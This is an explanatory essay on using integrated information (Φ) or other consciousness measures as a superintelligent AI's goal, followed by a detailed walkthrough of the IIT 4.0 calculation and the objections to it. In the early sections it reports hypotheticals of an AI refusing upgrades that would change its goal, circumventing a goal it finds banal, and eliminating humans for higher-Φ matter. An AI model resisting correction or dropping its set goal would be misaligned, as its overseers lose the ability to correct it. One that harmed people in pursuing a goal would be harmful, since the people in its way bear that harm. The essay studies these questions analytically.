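# Integrated information and other formal measures of consciousness as goals for an AI

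## Why anyone would give an AI a formula for consciousness as its goal

Integrated information, written Φ (the Greek letter phi), is a number that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed as a measure of consciousness. Roughly, it measures how far a system works as a single whole rather than as parts that would behave the same if someone cut the connections between them. It is part of his integrated information theory (IIT) and in principle applies to computer chips as well as brains. Other researchers have proposed formulas for how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. A few physicists and philosophers have asked whether a very capable AI could have such a quantity as its goal.

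A system is conscious, or has subjective experience, if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to be a person with toothache, and most people suppose there is nothing it is like to be a brick. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels to the one who has it. A person can be fully conscious and feel terrible, as someone in agony does. An AI's objective is the quantity that engineers build or train it to maximize, such as a chess program's chance of winning.

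The idea of giving an AI a goal about experience dates back to at least 2002, when Hibbard proposed programming superintelligent machines, meaning machines far better than people at almost every intellectual task, to maximise human happiness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) recounts that people responded by asking how such a program would evaluate whether it was succeeding. A formula for experience would be one answer. The more ambitious reason for wanting a formula concerns what happens to an AI's goal as the AI learns more about the world.

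### Tegmark's argument

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the argument in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He began with a claim he credits to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, that an AI with almost any final goal will achieve it better with better hardware, better software and a better model of the world. The AI also has a reason to keep its current goal. Most people would refuse a brain implant that raised their IQ if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones, and an AI should likewise refuse upgrades that would change its goal. If that is right, a friendly AI that improves itself will try to stay friendly.

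Tegmark doubted that an AI would keep its goal as it improved its world-model, because the two can conflict. People define goals using their current understanding of the world, and a better understanding may show that the things those goals refer to don't exist. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that souls don't exist. The goal is then undefined, so no action counts as progress towards it. Tegmark thought that "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" might also turn out to be undefined.

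Tegmark also worried that an AI that understood itself well enough might find its goal banal and look for a way around it, just as people worked out that their genes "built" them to reproduce and now use contraceptives. Giving the AI a formula as its goal does not address this worry. In *Friendly AI* (2017), an extract from his later book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark divided the problem into getting an AI to learn, adopt and retain human goals, and judged all three unsolved. A goal that can never become undefined removes one threat to retention, but an AI could still disregard it.

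Tegmark took a physicist's approach to the question of which goals would stay defined, treating everything as an arrangement of particles. Quantum effects aside, a fully specified goal for the whole future would state how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But time may have no end, and an arrangement reached earlier will usually not last. A function that scores every arrangement for "goodness" does not help much either. There are more than a googolplex (1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros) possible arrangements, and the vast majority have no stars, planets or people, so human preferences give little guidance on how to score them. Words like "good" and "happy" exist because evolution gave people preferences, and a superintelligent AI might not be able to define them rigorously.

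Tegmark concluded that the only goals we can currently program that are guaranteed to stay well defined are those expressed purely in physical quantities. Entropy is one, and a closed system already evolves to maximise it, but the result is a uniform universe in which nothing happens. He listed five others that looked definable:

- the fraction of all matter that takes the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*;
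- "causal entropy", a quantity from Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer that stands in for how many future opportunities remain open;
- the AI's own ability to predict the future, in the spirit of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent;
- the computational capacity of the universe;
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which Tononi has argued corresponds to integrated information.

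There is no purely physical reason to prefer any one of the five. Tegmark allowed a possible exception for consciousness, because a universe without it has no meaning on most reasonable definitions of "meaning". He returned to this concern in *Life 3.0*. IEEE Spectrum reported that the book's worst case is that humanity dies out and intelligent but unconscious AI replaces it, leaving the universe a "waste of space".

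Even so, Tegmark rejected the amount of consciousness as a goal in the next sentence. He asked whether it is really better to have 10 billion people in unbearable suffering than 9 billion people who feel happy. If each person contributes about the same amount, a goal that counts only the amount of consciousness scores the first world one ninth higher, because suffering does not affect the score. Formulas for valence seem like the natural fix, though he did not discuss any.

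He concluded that nobody has found a final goal that is both definable and desirable. He expected the definable ones to cause trouble because humans are a historical accident and do not appear to be the optimal solution to any well-defined problem in physics. Whatever physical quantity an AI maximises, some other use of the same matter will probably yield more of it than people do, so the AI can improve its score by eliminating them. An AI maximising Φ would have this incentive if some arrangement of atoms had more Φ per kilogram than a human being.

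### Do physical goals really stay defined?

Tegmark's guarantee is stronger than earlier work on the problem supports. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already formally analyzed goals that lose their definition. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent replaces its ontology and its goal no longer refers to anything in the new one. De Blanc's opening example is a physical goal, keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. An agent that knows only classical physics can define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined, it is no longer obvious how it should score outcomes against that goal.

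De Blanc proposed that the agent look for a map between its new model and its old one such that each can simulate the other as closely as possible, and then apply its old goal through the map. He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's old model of the corridor has four positions, and its new model has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new ends to the old ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still headed for the right-hand end. The result is encouraging, but the test used a very small world, and De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and said that it was not computationally feasible for large models.

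*Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difficulty with a seemingly precise goal. An AI is told to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the AI can only consider hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available explanation is that it lives inside a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, but nobody had a general rule for producing this behaviour. Even a sensible agent would face borderline cases, such as whether carbon-14, with its two extra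 neutrons, counts. The answer hardly matters for diamonds, but the entry compares the question to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where redrawing a category in terms of its newly discovered parts also settles a moral question.

More recent mathematics gives a better idea of which quantities are safe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. They proved that the first agent can be sure of recovering its own variable from any variable the second might use that fully explains the connection between the two parts, if and only if two conditions hold. The first agent's variable must also fully explain the connection, so that someone who knows its value learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other. Either part alone must also be enough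 to work out that value. The result survives small errors in both conditions.

Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives the same reading, and chunks that are far enough apart are roughly independent once the temperature is known. A successor theory that explains the same gas therefore has to contain the temperature somewhere. This gives De Blanc's thermostat-like agent a better chance of keeping its goal than it seemed to have, although it still has to find the temperature in the new theory. The protection comes from the redundancy of temperature across the gas, and a physical quantity without that redundancy would not have it.

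Consciousness does not come up in the paper, and Φ is not an obvious candidate for this protection. Φ depends on what a system loses when it is cut into parts, which an observer could hardly work out from one part alone. The case is less clear if the two "parts" are the same brain at two nearby moments. The online essay *How to get that Friendly Singularity* makes an older complaint from the opposite direction, contending that the scientific picture of the world leaves out consciousness by construction. On that view, a goal in purely physical terms could stay perfectly defined forever and still miss what its designers cared about. Many philosophers would reject the premise, but whichever side is correct, a quantity can be defined without being the right one.

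### Maximising and preserving

So far the AI's task has been to maximize a quantity. Someone who values consciousness might instead want an AI not to destroy the conscious beings that already exist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the general attitude behind this in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), where he described it as a bias towards retaining what is of value, even when something of greater value could replace it.

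Nebel (2021) notes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, believe morality can require ending one worthwhile life to create another. An AI that maximised total consciousness would reason the same way about Φ. Cohen objected that such reasoning treats a valuable thing as a mere vessel for its value.

Nebel agrees that people should not care about valuable things merely for the sake of their value, but he finds Cohen's principle too broad. Someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to hold on to it if a slightly better one is available. He proposes that the reason to preserve applies to beings for whom things can go well or badly, and that it comes from concern for their good. If he is right, an AI should preserve such beings but need not preserve their particular experiences.

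An instruction to keep the world's total Φ from falling would not protect people, because an AI could follow it and still replace every living person with hardware that has the same score. To protect people, the instruction has to refer to them individually and use the measure, if at all, to decide who is covered. It then works as a constraint, which the AI must not violate while it pursues some other objective.

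### A wish without a formula

People still want consciousness to guide advanced AI. In an essay of November 2025 on the forum LessWrong, Tuning, Klajer and Hayot (2025) proposed the protection of consciousness as a "meta-heuristic" for superintelligence, by which they mean a principle for choosing and revising an AI's more specific rules. Their main argument is that any goal presupposes some experience of the difference between reaching it and failing. They go as far as to write down a reward:

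R = α·(−IRREV) + β·PRESERV/CONT + γ·EQUITY + δ·WELL_NO_DOPING

IRREV is the risk of irreversible harm to conscious beings, and the AI must refuse or postpone any action that raises this risk above a threshold. The other terms stand for the continuity of conscious lives, the reduction of unjustified gaps in quality of experience, and well-being achieved without drug-like shortcuts.

None of the formula's four terms has a physical definition. Human annotators would score proposed actions on each term, and a second model would learn to predict their scores. Feedback and public debate would settle the weights and the threshold. R would therefore track what annotators believe about consciousness, and the essay itself states about 99% confidence that science has no consensus on what consciousness is. The proposal leans towards preserving conscious beings, and its red line is their irreversible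 elimination. The essay is a minor text, which LessWrong labelled as insufficient in quality under its standard for AI content.

Better-known people have expressed the same wish in even less formal terms. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that companies should aim for an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". Patel, the host, replied that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so humans would be a very small fraction of what such a system cared about. Sutskever conceded that it might not be the best criterion, and said that people might not like the results if a powerful enough system pursued even this goal single-mindedly. When SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, Musk included in their mission the aim to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s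 SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*), without attaching a measure to it.

The practical case for a formula is weaker now that AI systems understand ordinary language, because programmers no longer have to reduce every concept to code. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) pointed out that "harm" was too ill-defined for traditional programming and that language-based AI changes the situation. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI should behave, generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. But Tegmark's worry still applies, because an AI that learns the word "suffering" from people also learns the picture of the world that came with it, and it may later outgrow that picture.

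### What a formula would have to do

To do the job Tegmark had in mind, a formula must give a definite value for any physical system, including systems that do not exist yet, because an AI choosing among possible futures will have to compare things nobody has ever built. The AI must also be able to estimate that value well enough to act on it, using measurements and computing power it could really have. It could not use a quantity that takes longer than the age of the universe to compute to decide which of two actions is better, even if that quantity were perfectly defined.

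The number must rise and fall with what matters in experience. The amount of consciousness does not do this if Tegmark's example of the 10 billion and the 9 billion is fair, and anyone proposing a measure of valence would have to show that it does better. Finally, the number must keep tracking what matters while an AI optimises it. This condition is much harder to check than the others because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. Researchers can compare a formula with the reports of people who are awake, asleep or under anaesthetic, but an AI that maximised the formula would look for whatever scores highest, which may be nothing like a person.

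## How integrated information is calculated

An AI with Φ as its objective would need a procedure for calculating it from a description of a physical system. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current procedure in full. The procedure produces two numbers that are easy to confuse. System phi, written φs, measures how much a system would lose if it were cut into independent parts, and is used to determine which systems are conscious. Φ is calculated last, by adding up the internal structure of a system that has already qualified as conscious, and proponents of IIT interpret it as the quantity of consciousness.

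### From axioms to requirements

Tononi and his colleagues start from experience rather than the brain. They list six properties, called axioms, that they think every conceivable experience has. For each axiom, they ask what a physical system must be like to account for it, and they call the answers postulates. By "physical" they mean only that something has causes and effects.

| Axiom | Claim about experience | Requirement on the physical system |
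|---|---|---|
| Existence | Experience exists | Its units have causes and effects |
| Intrinsicality | Experience exists for itself | The system has causes and effects within itself |
| Information | Each experience is a specific one | The system's current state picks out one cause state and one effect state |
| Integration | Each experience is a single whole | The system does this as a whole, so cutting it into parts loses something |
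| Exclusion | Each experience has definite borders | One definite set of units does this, namely the most irreducible set |
| Composition | Each experience has structure | Subsets of the units have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

Someone who wakes up facing a white wall sees the wall, the bed and their own body in one experience (integration). The experience includes the whole scene, not just its left half, but leaves out the wall behind their head (exclusion). They experience their body as lying on the bed (composition).

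The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms, and Albantakis and colleagues call the step between them an inference to a good explanation. Some axioms are also less secure than others. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, regard exclusion as a reasonable assumption but say that introspection does not make it obvious. The mathematics also relies on two principles that are not among the axioms. The principle of maximal existence, that "what exists is what exists the most", settles most choices between candidates. The principle of minimal existence, that nothing exists more than the least it exists, is why a system's score depends on its weakest point. Someone who accepted all six axioms could reject either principle and get different numbers.

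Albantakis and colleagues also considered mood but left it out of the axioms because an experience without any mood is conceivable. The axioms therefore don't make Φ rise with pleasure or fall with pain, so Tegmark's 10 billion suffering people could score higher than 9 billion happy ones.

### The table of probabilities

The calculation starts with a set of units, each with a few possible states, and a table of transition probabilities. For each current state of the system, the table gives the probability of every possible state one time step later. A system of n on/off units has 2<sup>n</sup> states, so ten units need a table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. In principle, an experimenter fills in the table by putting the system into each state in turn and recording what follows. Watching the system run is not enough, because it may never enter most of its states. The table contains nothing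 about what the units are made of, so a circuit of neurons and a circuit of transistors with the same table get the same scores.

Two very small systems illustrate the rest of the calculation. In the mutual pair, units A and B each copy the other's previous state. In the separate pair, each unit copies its own previous state. Suppose copying never fails and every unit is currently on.

### Information about causes and effects

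The next step asks how much the system's current state tells about its own next state and its own previous state. For the next state the formula is

effect information = p(e | s) × log₂[ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

where s is the current state, e is a possible next state, p(e | s) is the probability that s leads to e, and p(e) is the average probability of e over all possible current states, counting each equally. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of e above chance. The factor in front reduces the result if s could also lead to many other states. For the previous state the formula is

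cause information = p(c | s) × log₂[ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

where c is a possible previous state, p(s | c) is the probability that c leads to s, p(s) is the average of that probability over all possible previous states, and p(c | s) is the probability that the system came from c, assuming that all previous states were equally likely beforehand. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit. The calculation keeps the effect state e and the cause state c that score highest.

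In the mutual pair, on-on leads to on-on with probability 1. The probability by chance would be ¼, because no two of the four states lead to the same state. The effect information is 1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2 ibits, and the cause information is also 2 ibits. The separate pair has the same values, because on-on leads to on-on there too.

Noise and duplication both reduce cause and effect information. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of four reliable units, each following a different rule, that has 4 ibits of each. When one unit entered the state its rule specifies only 60% of the time, both values fell to 1.95. When that unit was given the same rule as another, effect information fell to 3 and cause information to 1.5, because two different past states could now have produced the same present state.

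### Cutting the system at its weakest point

Cutting a connection means replacing the signal it carries with random noise. A partition, written θ, divides the system into two or more parts and, for each part, cuts its inputs from the rest of the system, its outputs to the rest, or both. The loss from a partition is

φs(θ) = min{ p(e | s) × log₂[ p(e | s) / p<sub>θ</sub>(e | s) ], p(c | s) × log₂[ p(s | c) / p<sub>θ</sub>(s | c) ] }

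Here e and c are the effect and cause states from the previous step, p<sub>θ</sub> is the corresponding probability after the cut, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities in the braces. A negative logarithm counts as zero. The system's score is its loss at the weakest partition θ\*:

φs = φs(θ\*), where θ\* is the partition with the smallest φs(θ) / N(θ)

N(θ) is the number of connections that θ would cut if every unit were connected to every other. It is the sum, over all parts, of the number of units in the part times the number of units whose signals to that part θ cuts. If the loss were not divided by N(θ), cutting off a single unit would often look like the weakest partition just because it cuts few connections. The division is used only to choose the partition, and φs is that partition's undivided loss.

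Cutting the connection from B to A in the mutual pair makes A equally likely to be on or off, while B is still certain to be on, so the probability of on-on falls from 1 to ½. The loss is 1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1 ibit. If the partition cuts both connections, the probability falls to ¼ and the loss is 2 ibits. Both partitions lose 1 ibit per connection cut, so they tie. Under the 2023 rules, the larger loss counts in a tie, so the mutual pair has a φs of 2 ibits.

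The separate pair has no connection between A and B, so a cut between them leaves the probability of on-on at 1. Since log₂(1 / 1) = 0, φs is zero. The separate pair has as much information about itself as the mutual pair, but each unit supplies half of it independently, and the pair as a whole adds none.

Real systems mostly fall between these extremes. Marshall and colleagues compared three noisy networks of four units. In the first, which had no obvious weak point, the best cut destroyed 48% of the information the system had about itself. In the second, made of two tightly linked pairs with weak links between them, it destroyed 21%. In the third, where one unit had only weak links to the others, it destroyed 10%.

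### Why feed-forward networks score zero

In a feed-forward network, signals travel in only one direction. Suppose A sends signals to B, B sends signals to C, and none return. C sends no signals to the rest of the system, so a partition that cuts only C's outputs changes no probabilities. Its loss is zero, and no partition can have a smaller loss, so φs is zero. The same argument applies to a network of any size that has a part with no route back to the rest.

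The result depends on allowing one-way cuts. If every partition had to cut the connections between C and the others in both directions, it would also remove the signal from B to C, and the loss would be positive. Marshall and colleagues defend one-way cuts by arguing that a unit that cannot affect the rest of a system is not really part of it. Someone who doesn't share that view could reasonably want a different measure.

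Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a feed-forward system can reproduce the input–output behaviour of any recurrent system (one with loops) that works in discrete steps. If IIT is right, any conscious system of this kind could have an unconscious counterpart that behaves identically, so an AI could not find out which systems are conscious by watching their behaviour.

### Choosing the complex

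A brain contains many overlapping sets of neurons with a φs above zero, but under the exclusion postulate they cannot all be conscious. The calculation therefore finds φs for every possible set of units, keeps the set with the highest value, discards every set that overlaps with it, and repeats this on the remaining units. Each set it keeps is called a complex, and according to IIT each complex is one subject of experience. In principle, the search also covers different grains, meaning different sizes of unit (such as molecules, single neurons or groups of neurons) and different timescales (such as milliseconds or seconds), and selects the grain with the highest φs.

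In the mutual pair, A alone scores zero because its next state depends entirely on B. The pair is therefore the only complex. In the separate pair, the whole scores zero, but each unit alone has 1 ibit of information about itself. A single unit can't be divided, so all of that information counts as integrated, and under the 2023 rules the separate pair is two complexes.

A complex only needs a higher φs than the sets that overlap with it, so its φs can be low. Marshall and colleagues give an example with eight units that splits into three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φs 0.49), a ring-like cluster of five units (0.12), and a noisy pair (0.06). Exclusion can also rule out systems that look unified from outside. In one six-unit network from Albantakis and colleagues, the whole has a φs of 0.15, but four of its units together have 0.27, so the whole is not a complex.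 If a small change in wiring raised the whole's φs above that of the four, the four would stop being a subject in their own right, even if nothing within them had changed.

### From φs to Φ

Once the calculation has found a complex, it examines every subset of the complex's units. A subset contributes a distinction if its current state specifies a cause and an effect within the complex, and if cutting up the subset's link to either one would lose information. The distinction's value, φd, is the smaller of the two losses. Its cause and effect must also agree with the cause and effect states that the complex as a whole specifies.

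Distinctions can be about the same thing. If the causes or effects of several distinctions include the same unit in the same state, those distinctions form a relation, with the value

φr = the smallest, over the distinctions in the relation, of k × φd / u

where k is the number of units they share and u is the number of different units in that distinction's own cause and effect. A unit counts twice in u if the cause and the effect put it in different states. Finally,

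Φ = Σφd + Σφr

where the first sum runs over all the distinctions in the complex and the second over all the relations. There is no further cut at this stage.

Φ for the mutual pair can be calculated by hand. A being on implies that B was on and will be on, which makes a distinction worth 1 ibit. B being on implies the same about A, which makes another distinction worth 1 ibit. A and B do not make a third distinction together, because jointly they imply only what each implies separately. The two distinctions concern different units, so there is no relation between them. But the cause and effect of A's distinction are both "B on", and by definition this overlap is a relation of the distinction with itself, with k = 1, u = 1 and a value of 1 ibit. The same is true of B's distinction. The total is Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits.

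Each unit of the separate pair has one distinction and one such relation, so each has a Φ of 2 ibits. An AI adding up Φ over the whole world would count 4 ibits for each pair, so it would be indifferent between one subject and two smaller ones.

Relations make Φ grow so fast. A complex of n units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 distinctions. Any set of distinctions may form a relation, so there can be up to 2<sup>(2<sup>n</sup> − 1)</sup> − 1 relations. Six units can have up to 63 distinctions and about nine quintillion relations.

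### What the published networks show

Albantakis and colleagues calculated these values for a number of small networks. The clearest comparisons are in this table, in ibits.

| Network | Units | φs of the whole | Φ of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in which each unit copies the one before | 6 | 1.74 | 7.65 |
| Lattice of specialised units | 6 | above 0 | 11,452 |
| Mixed excitatory and inhibitory network | 5 | 1.1 | 22.26 |
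| Coin counter, first design | 3 | 2 | 21.01 |
| Coin counter, second design | 3 | 2 | 3.64 |
| Coin counter, third design | 3 | 0 | not a complex |

The ring and the lattice each have six units, the same noise setting and the same current state, with one unit on and five off. The lattice has about 1,500 times as much Φ. Its units follow different rules and share some of their inputs and outputs, which gives it 27 distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations.

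The ring's figure of 7.65 ibits is the sum of its distinctions and relations. Each unit copies its neighbour correctly about 98.2% of the time, which makes each of the six distinctions worth about 0.956 ibits, or 5.74 in total. Each distinction has one unit as its cause and another as its effect, so the effect of one can coincide with the cause of another. This could happen in six places, but in two of them the distinctions specify different states for the shared unit. That leaves four relations, each worth half of 0.956 ibits, or 1.91 in total. No two units in the ring do anything jointly that they do not do separately, so there are few distinctions and relations to add.

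Two other six-unit networks split into smaller parts and had low values of Φ. One, in which all signals had to pass through a bottleneck, split into a pair and four single units. The other, which consisted of three tightly linked pairs with weak links between them, split into those pairs. A three-unit coin counter has a higher Φ than the six-unit ring, so the number of units is a poor predictor of Φ.

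The three coin counters all open a gate after the eighth coin and go through an equivalent cycle of eight internal states. They differ in how their three units interact. The first two designs have the same φs, but the first has almost six times the Φ of the second, so an AI that maximised Φ would have reason to prefer it, while an AI that maximised φs would not. The third design has only feed-forward connections from one unit to the other two, so it scores zero as a whole and splits into three tiny complexes.

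In the five-unit network, switching one unit from on to off lowered Φ only somewhat. Disabling the same unit, so that it could never be on, shrank the complex to four units and lowered Φ to 3.35. An inactive unit still counts because it could have been active. By the same logic, a system that stays in one state and does nothing can have a high Φ.

### The 2025 change to φs

All the figures in that table follow the 2023 rules. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2025), in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, have since redefined φs. They argue that a system whose next state is certain has no alternatives from its own point of view, and so cannot make a difference to itself. So they added a quantity, intrinsic differentiation, which is −log₂ p(e | s) on the effect side and −log₂ p(c | s) on the cause side. It is zero if the state is certain and grows as the state becomes less certain. φs can no longer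 exceed either value, so every fully deterministic system now scores zero.

Tanabe (2026), in *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy*, worked out what this means for a ring of n units that each copy the one before with probability η (the Greek letter eta), when all the units are in the same state:

φs = min{ 2η<sup>n</sup> log₂(2η), −n log₂ η }

The first term is the loss at the weakest partition, which always cuts two connections. The second term is the new limit. The mutual pair is a ring with n = 2, so the formula gives its score as a function of reliability under each set of rules.

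| Probability of copying correctly | φs, 2023 rules | φs, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.93 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

Under the 2023 rules, more reliable copying always raises φs. Under the 2025 rules, the pair's score peaks at about 0.75 ibits, when reliability is about 0.77, and more reliable copying beyond that point lowers it. An AI that maximised φs under the 2023 rules would therefore try to remove noise from such a system, while one that maximised it under the 2025 rules would add some. The six-unit ring's score drops from 1.74 to about 0.16 under the 2025 rules, and the scores of the coin counters, which are deterministic, drop to zero unless some coarser grain gives them a positive score.

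Tanabe also compared two noisy three-unit networks, with all units on and a reliability of 0.75. One was a ring, and the other was two units connected to each other plus a unit that copied itself. From that state, both networks have exactly the same probability of going into each possible next state, but the ring has a φs of 0.49 and the other network as a whole has a φs of zero. Someone who could perfectly predict what follows from the current state would therefore still need to know the wiring, or what would happen from other states, to calculate φs.

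### Earlier versions

Results about "integrated information" go back to 2003, and its definition has changed several times since. According to *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026), the versions differ mainly in how they measure the difference between the whole system and the cut one, and in their definitions of the cut system. An appendix to the preprint of the IIT 4.0 paper, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), gives the details.

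The calculation in IIT 1.0 (2003–2004) did not depend on the system's current state. The calculation in IIT 2.0 (2008) did, but it included only causes, not effects. It measured the loss from a cut with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. IIT 3.0, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) presented in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, was the first version with explicit axioms and postulates. It replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the earth mover's distance and had no explicit relations. It also calculated the system's internal structure before testing integration, whereas IIT 4.0 first uses φs to find the complex and then calculates its internal structure.

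The meaning of Φ has changed between versions of the theory. In IIT 3.0, Φ counted only the distinctions that the weakest partition affected. In IIT 4.0, Φ is the sum of all the distinctions and relations, and φs is the test for integration. A proof that a device has a large Φ under the 2008 or 2014 definition therefore does not show that it has a large Φ, or even a positive φs, under the current one.

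Even small revisions can change the results. The six-unit lattice had a Φ of 6,747 in the preprint and 11,452 in the version published ten months later. Switching off one unit of the five-unit network raised Φ in the preprint but lowered it in the published paper.

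## Whether the quantity is defined for real systems and can be computed

Whether Φ has a value, whether a program could find it in principle, and whether one could find it in practice are separate questions. Chess has a definite result under perfect play, and a program that tried every possible game would eventually find it, but no computer could finish in a useful time. Φ, by contrast, may not have a value for a brain at all.

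Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers have calculated Φ only for toy networks of a few on/off units that update in step and have no memory or internal parts. Neurons are not like this, and they can be divided down to individual particles.

### Systems with memory

Barrett and Mediano (2019) argued in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined* that Φ has no definite value for physical systems in general. Their paper addressed IIT 3.0, but Barrett and colleagues restated the main objections against IIT 4.0 in April 2026.

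The first problem is that the table of transition probabilities describes a system fully only if, once the present state is known, the past gives no further information about what happens next. Mathematicians call such systems Markovian. If a model records only whether each neuron is firing now, two silent neurons may behave differently in the next millisecond because one fired a moment ago and has not recovered. Brain activity depends on its past in this way at many levels, from electrical signals recorded at the scalp to currents through single channels in a cell's membrane.

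Barrett and Mediano give the example of a counter that goes up or down by 1 at each step, with equal probability, and an indicator that is on whenever the counter is above a threshold. When the indicator is on, it has a ½ probability of staying on if the counter is just above the threshold, and is certain to stay on if the counter is any higher. The indicator's table must give a single probability of staying on, averaged over the counter's possible values, and IIT treats those values as equally likely. But the counter has no upper limit, and no probability distribution gives equal weight to infinitely many values. Averaging over only the first ten values above the threshold gives 0.95, and averaging over the first hundred gives 0.995. As more values are included, the average approaches 1, which would mean that the indicator never turns off.

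IIT rules out using the frequencies with which the states actually occur, although doing so would often give an answer. Albantakis and colleagues hold that how much a system exists for itself cannot depend on an observer, so the calculation must use equal probabilities. Barrett and Mediano add that a system's behaviour could change once recording stopped, so an observer would never know whether the record was complete.

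One of several possible repairs is to count the past as part of the present state. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, noted that this turns any system with a finite memory into a memoryless one. He also noted that any system obeying classical physics is memoryless if the description is detailed enough and the time step short enough. Barrett and Mediano considered including longer and longer stretches of the past, with all histories equally likely, but for some systems, including the random counter, the result does not converge. They also argue that finding one memoryless description is not enough, because IIT takes the maximum over all descriptions of a system, and a single description with no value leaves that maximum undefined.

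Kleiner and Tull suggested in 2021 that the calculation could use whole future trajectories instead of just the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that IIT still has to predict one part of a system while treating the present state of another part as unknown. If the past also matters, giving equal probabilities to the unknown part's present states is not enough to determine the prediction. They think the only solution may be a formula that uses the system's structure at one instant and ignores past and future states. That would be a major change to a theory that starts from causes and effects, and they are agnostic about whether it can work.

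The objection is less decisive if matter has smallest units. Albantakis and colleagues say that an analysis should ideally start from the smallest units anyone can observe and manipulate. If there were finitely many of these, each with finitely many states and no memory, equal probabilities over their joint states would fix a number for every coarser description, including descriptions with memory. The random counter is an exception only because it has no upper limit. A defender of IIT could therefore say that Φ has a value and that we don't know the table for the smallest units. Barrett and colleagues' discussion of physics counts against this reply, because the most successful fundamental theories describe continuous fields changing in continuous time, and IIT does not derive its discrete units from anything in physics.

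### Continuous quantities

The voltage across a neuron's membrane can take any value in a range with no precise limits, so here too the possible values can't all be given equal probability. An analyst could sort the voltages into bins, but the result would depend on the number and edges of the bins. Under IIT, the right bins are those that give the highest score. Barrett and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the score stays bounded as the bins get finer, and if it does not, there is no highest score.

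The mutual pair from the previous section, in which two units copy each other, shows how this could go wrong. With two states per unit, its φs is 2 ibits under the 2023 rules. With k states per unit and perfect copying, the same calculation gives 2 log₂ k ibits, which is 20 for 1,024 states and grows without limit as k increases. Noise would probably stop the growth in a real circuit, because very fine bins make each particular next state improbable, but nobody has shown that this always happens.

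### Units and time steps

The choice of time step can change how many subjects a system contains. Each unit of the mutual pair returns to its original state after two steps, so an observer who looked only at every second step would see the separate pair, in which each unit copies itself. Under the 2023 rules, the one-step description gives one subject with a φs of 2, and the two-step description gives two subjects with a φs of 1 each. IIT uses the description with the higher φs, which is the one-step description in this case.

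That rule is easy to apply to two units, but applying it to a piece of matter means searching over every way of dividing the matter into units, every way of defining the units' states and every time step. Barrett and colleagues say nobody has investigated how to do this. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2017) assume in *PyPhi*, the standard software for calculating Φ, that the user has already supplied the right description.

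It is hard to know how to model a brain for the calculation, a difficulty the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised in 2014 in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*. A crude model might use one on/off variable per neuron and a time step of a millisecond. A better one might need firing rates, the internal states of neurons and neurotransmitter levels, and it is unclear whether it makes sense to set all of these at random, as the calculation requires.

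### Ties and rival formulas

Even with a fixed description, the rules may not give a single value for Φ. Under the 2008 rules, the weakest partition was found after adjusting for the sizes of the parts, and Φ was the unadjusted loss at that partition. Aaronson described a system of n units in which all partitions tie for weakest after the adjustment. Their unadjusted losses differ by a factor of up to n/2, so for 1,000 units the candidates for Φ differ by a factor of up to 500. Tononi's definition did not specify which to use. The 2023 rule that the larger loss counts in a tie removes this ambiguity. IIT 3.0 had similar ambiguities, and Krohn and Ostwald (2016) reported in *Computing Integrated Information* that ties can leave the theory with more than one description of the same experience.

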